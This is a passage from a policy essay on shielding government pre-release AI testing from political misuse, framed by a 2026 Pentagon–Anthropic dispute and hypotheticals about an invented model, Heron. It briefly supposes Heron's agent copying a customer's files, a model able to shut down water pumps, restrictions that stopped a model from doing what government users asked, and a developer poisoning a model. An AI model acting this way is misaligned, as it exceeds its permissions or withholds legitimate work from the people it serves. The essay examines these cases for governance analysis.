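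The D.C. Circuit's majority took a similar view, writing that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, notes that the court had in mind occasions when Claude's restrictions had stopped the model from doing what government users asked.

This is a strong argument about war, because voters can remove a government that misjudges a risk but can't remove Dario Amodei. Applied to safety channels, the argument would be that officials who learn that a model is dangerous have to weigh that against everything else they know, including intelligence that the developer has never seen. A use limit would bind them to a rule that somebody wrote years earlier, without knowing what the danger would be.

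Distrust makes the conflict worse. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer in the D.C. Circuit, suggested that trust was the main issue and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines" from Anthropic, according to Axios. An official who shares that fear will probably doubt the company's safety reports. That doubt would be a good reason to test the company's models more thoroughly, which is difficult if the dispute has stopped the testing.

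### The case for fixed legal process

In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate their terms, but argues that it must do so through ordinary procurement procedures. Anthropic also has a large financial stake in the dispute. Defense News reported the company's claim that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation before a planned stock market listing.

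The four trade associations that backed Anthropic want "stable rules, predictable terms, and legal channels for dispute resolution", in the words of TechNet's brief. They warn that technology companies will reconsider selling to the government if an agency can turn a contract dispute into a national security finding. They also have a commercial interest, because their members sell to the government and many build products with Claude. Some were using Claude to find and repair software vulnerabilities, so a ban on one developer can disrupt security work at other companies.

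Several scholars with less to gain reached similar conclusions. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Rosen points out that the Pentagon could have ended the contract or reopened it to competition, and she fears that the designation will discourage companies from working with the defence sector. In *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, Calvert (2026) criticises officials for making flimsy security allegations and attacking companies on social media. His objection is notable because he writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank that often favours a strong defence.

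Legal process may protect companies less than its supporters expect. In *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) called the designation "political theater" and predicted that it would not hold up legally, but one of the two designations has survived so far. Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

The two camps disagree less than the litigation suggests. Thayer agrees that "national security cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review". Duffy, in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, condemns the ban but thinks Congress should decide how the military may use AI, rather than companies through their terms of service. MeriTalk reported that even Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by lawful means.

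Most of the case for political control concerns how the military uses a product it has bought, which insulation would not change. The Pentagon could cancel every contract for Claude while CAISI kept testing the next version. But AFPI's principle does affect who should write a use limit. A limit that CAISI and a developer negotiated privately would resemble the private permission structure that O'Neill objects to, whereas if Congress wrote it, elected politicians would have decided in advance how officials may use the information.

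Political control also depends on good information. Rosen notes that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy accepted imperfect alignment, meaning models that don't reliably do what people intend, as a smaller risk than moving too slowly. An elected government may make that choice, but without frank test results it can't know how much risk it is accepting.

These replies don't answer the part of the objection about emergencies. A use limit that kept officials from acting on an urgent danger would deprive the state of power it ought to have, so the third premise is true only if the limit has exceptions.

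### Capture and accountability

A body that is independent of the president may still depend on the companies it tests. It needs their models, their engineers' time and sometimes their computing power, and its staff may hope to work for them. If its reviewers gradually became too lenient, the body's independence would make it hard for the White House to correct them.

Michael believes something like this has already happened. In the podcast interview, he said Anthropic had helped write President Biden's executive order on AI and that the Biden administration had "anointed" it as a winner. He is hardly neutral, but a large developer could well gain from safety rules that smaller rivals find expensive.

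Political dependence creates the risk of a different kind of capture. R Street Institute's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem* predicts that companies under political threat will spend more time and money cultivating officials. If a commerce secretary can use a test result however he likes, developers have a strong reason to please him. Limiting how results can be used would weaken that reason, but developers would then have more to gain from influencing the testers.

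The best protection is probably to give the testing body no power to approve or ban anything. It would report what a model can do, and elected officials would decide how to respond. Congress could still set the body's budget, question its head and have outside experts repeat a sample of its tests. Congress could make staff wait a year before joining a company whose models they had tested, and give the head a fixed term, as far as the Constitution lets it limit the president's power to dismiss officials.

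This premise is still the weakest of the four. Outsiders can notice that a testing body has become too lenient only if they can see its work, and some of the most important results are classified. Members of Congress with access to classified information could review those results, but few have the technical knowledge to spot a test that was too easy. It would be a useful warning sign if a body repeatedly rated models safer than independent evaluators rated the same versions.

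### When the developer withholds cooperation

Developers also have leverage. Suppose the maker of Heron, the invented model, loses a $200 million defence contract and tells officials that CAISI won't see its next model until they restore the contract. The officials can either give in or let the company release a model that no government specialist has examined. Because testing is voluntary, the company would probably be within its rights to withhold the model.

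The public record doesn't show Anthropic withholding tests to apply pressure in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Michael has worried about a more extreme case, in which a rogue developer might "poison the model" so that it failed the military. Withholding a test is much easier and requires no sabotage.

AFPI's warning about suppliers that can withhold technology applies more strongly to testing than to weapons. The Pentagon could replace Claude with other companies' models, but only Anthropic can give testers an unreleased Anthropic model.

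A duty to keep testing could weaken developers if it also kept them from ending military contracts. Duffy observes that walking away is a company's only real way to enforce limits in such a contract, and that OpenAI named termination as its remedy if the government broke their agreement. Developers should keep that option. They can stop supplying a customer that breaks their terms and still supply the tester.

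Insulation therefore has to bind both sides. If it bound only the government, developers would get protection for their reports but could still threaten to stop testing, and Congress would be right to reject the deal. If it bound only developers, they would have to keep supplying material that officials could use to punish them. Developers would then probably do only what the rule required, delivering the model on time with very little explanation.

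The government and the developer can face different penalties for a breach. A government that misused a test result could lose the right to rely on it in court, while a developer that withheld a model could lose protection for its later reports. The developer should keep protection for its earlier reports, because otherwise officials who wanted to use them against it would have a reason to provoke a breach.

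### A report that reveals a crime

Heron's maker reports that its agent copied a customer's files. The logs attached to the report also show that a manager deleted records of an earlier incident after investigators asked for them.

If the use limit covered everything in the report, the company could shield evidence of a crime by including it. But an exception for any possible crime would be far too broad, because a person who deliberately did what an AI agent did in a control incident might be guilty of hacking. Officials could therefore treat many serious incidents as suspected crimes, and developers would stop reporting them.

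The exception should therefore cover deliberate wrongdoing by people. An AI reporting office could follow NASA's practice with aviation reports by passing the evidence about the manager to prosecutors while protecting the company's honest account of the copied files. The prosecutors should not share that evidence with officials who are fighting the company over a contract.

Carelessness is a harder case. If the manager had lost the records through poor backups, the report would stay protected and officials would need other evidence to penalise the company, so some negligent developers would escape a penalty. But the customer could still sue using its own records, and the authority would at least know that the backups were failing.

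### A test that finds an imminent danger

On Monday a government tester finds that a new version of Heron can break into a common type of water pump and shut it down. The release is on Thursday. The developer disputes the result and refuses to delay the release, and the government is already suing the developer over a contract.

Officials must be able to delay the release before a court has heard the case, because a mistaken delay would do less harm than a mistaken release. A delay loses the developer some sales and may let a rival launch first, whereas the release may leave whole towns without water. The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would not have let officials act that early.

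The danger exception would also be the easiest to abuse, since an official who wanted to hurt a developer could describe almost any new capability as a threat. Four conditions would make that harder:

- The testing body, rather than anyone involved in the dispute, describes the danger in writing and gives the developer the evidence.
- The harm would be serious and could plausibly happen before a court could rule. Testers don't have to be certain.
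- The restriction covers only the dangerous model or capability, and lets testers and the developer's engineers keep working on a repair.
- It expires after 14 days unless a judge extends it.

The June export order would have failed to meet at least the first and third of the four conditions. Officials with a better case could have met all four within about a day.

The government's lawyers still couldn't use the result in the contract case. The water pumps would be safe either way, and the developer would know that a bad result could delay a product but couldn't make it lose an unrelated lawsuit.

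### A developer that suspends access after being blacklisted

The government blacklists Heron's maker after a quarrel over prices. The chief executive responds by suspending all pre-release testing.

Whether this is fair depends on the grounds for the blacklisting, which the company may not know. If officials used earlier test results to justify it, the company has good reason to expect them to do so again. If they acted only on the price dispute, the company is using public safety to get its contract back. A court could take many months to establish the grounds, and the next model may be ready in weeks.

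A workable rule would take effect before the answer is known. The developer would keep supplying models, but it could ask an arbiter to seal new results within days so that only the testers could read them. The danger exception would still apply. If the developer refused even sealed testing, its later reports would lose protection, and the testing body would announce that it had not examined the new model.

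The government would also have to exempt testing from its blacklisting order, or the testers might not be allowed to run Heron at all. A company that had just lost much of its income might cut the staff who support outside testers, so the government could offer to pay for their time. Even then, only a law could stop a developer from leaving a purely voluntary agreement.

### The exceptions a use limit needs

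The three cases show why insulation needs exceptions for crime, danger and withheld cooperation. Two more exceptions are needed to bind both parties, because without them a developer could lie in a protected report or quote its reports selectively in court.

| Exception | What officials could do | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate crime | Send the relevant evidence to prosecutors | Doesn't cover carelessness or the model's own actions |
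| False report | Use the report to prove that the developer lied or hid important facts | Honest mistakes and prompt corrections stay protected |
| Imminent danger | Restrict the model and warn possible victims | Written finding, narrow scope and a 14-day limit |
| Withheld cooperation | Use reports that the developer files after refusing sealed testing | Earlier reports stay protected |
| Developer's own use | Answer with related reports if the developer cites its cooperation in court | Only reports on the same subject |

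The last exception would have mattered in 2026. In Judge Lin's court, Anthropic could still have cited its discussions with officials about Mythos, but the government could have replied with anything from those discussions that supported its side.

Evidence that officials find for themselves needs no exception. An AI rule could bar evidence that a report led them to, as aviation's rule does, provided the agency had to show where its evidence came from. Agencies would find this a nuisance, because they would need to keep the staff who read reports apart from the staff who build cases, and to record when and why each investigation began. Without those records, a developer would have little chance of proving that an investigator had started from its report.
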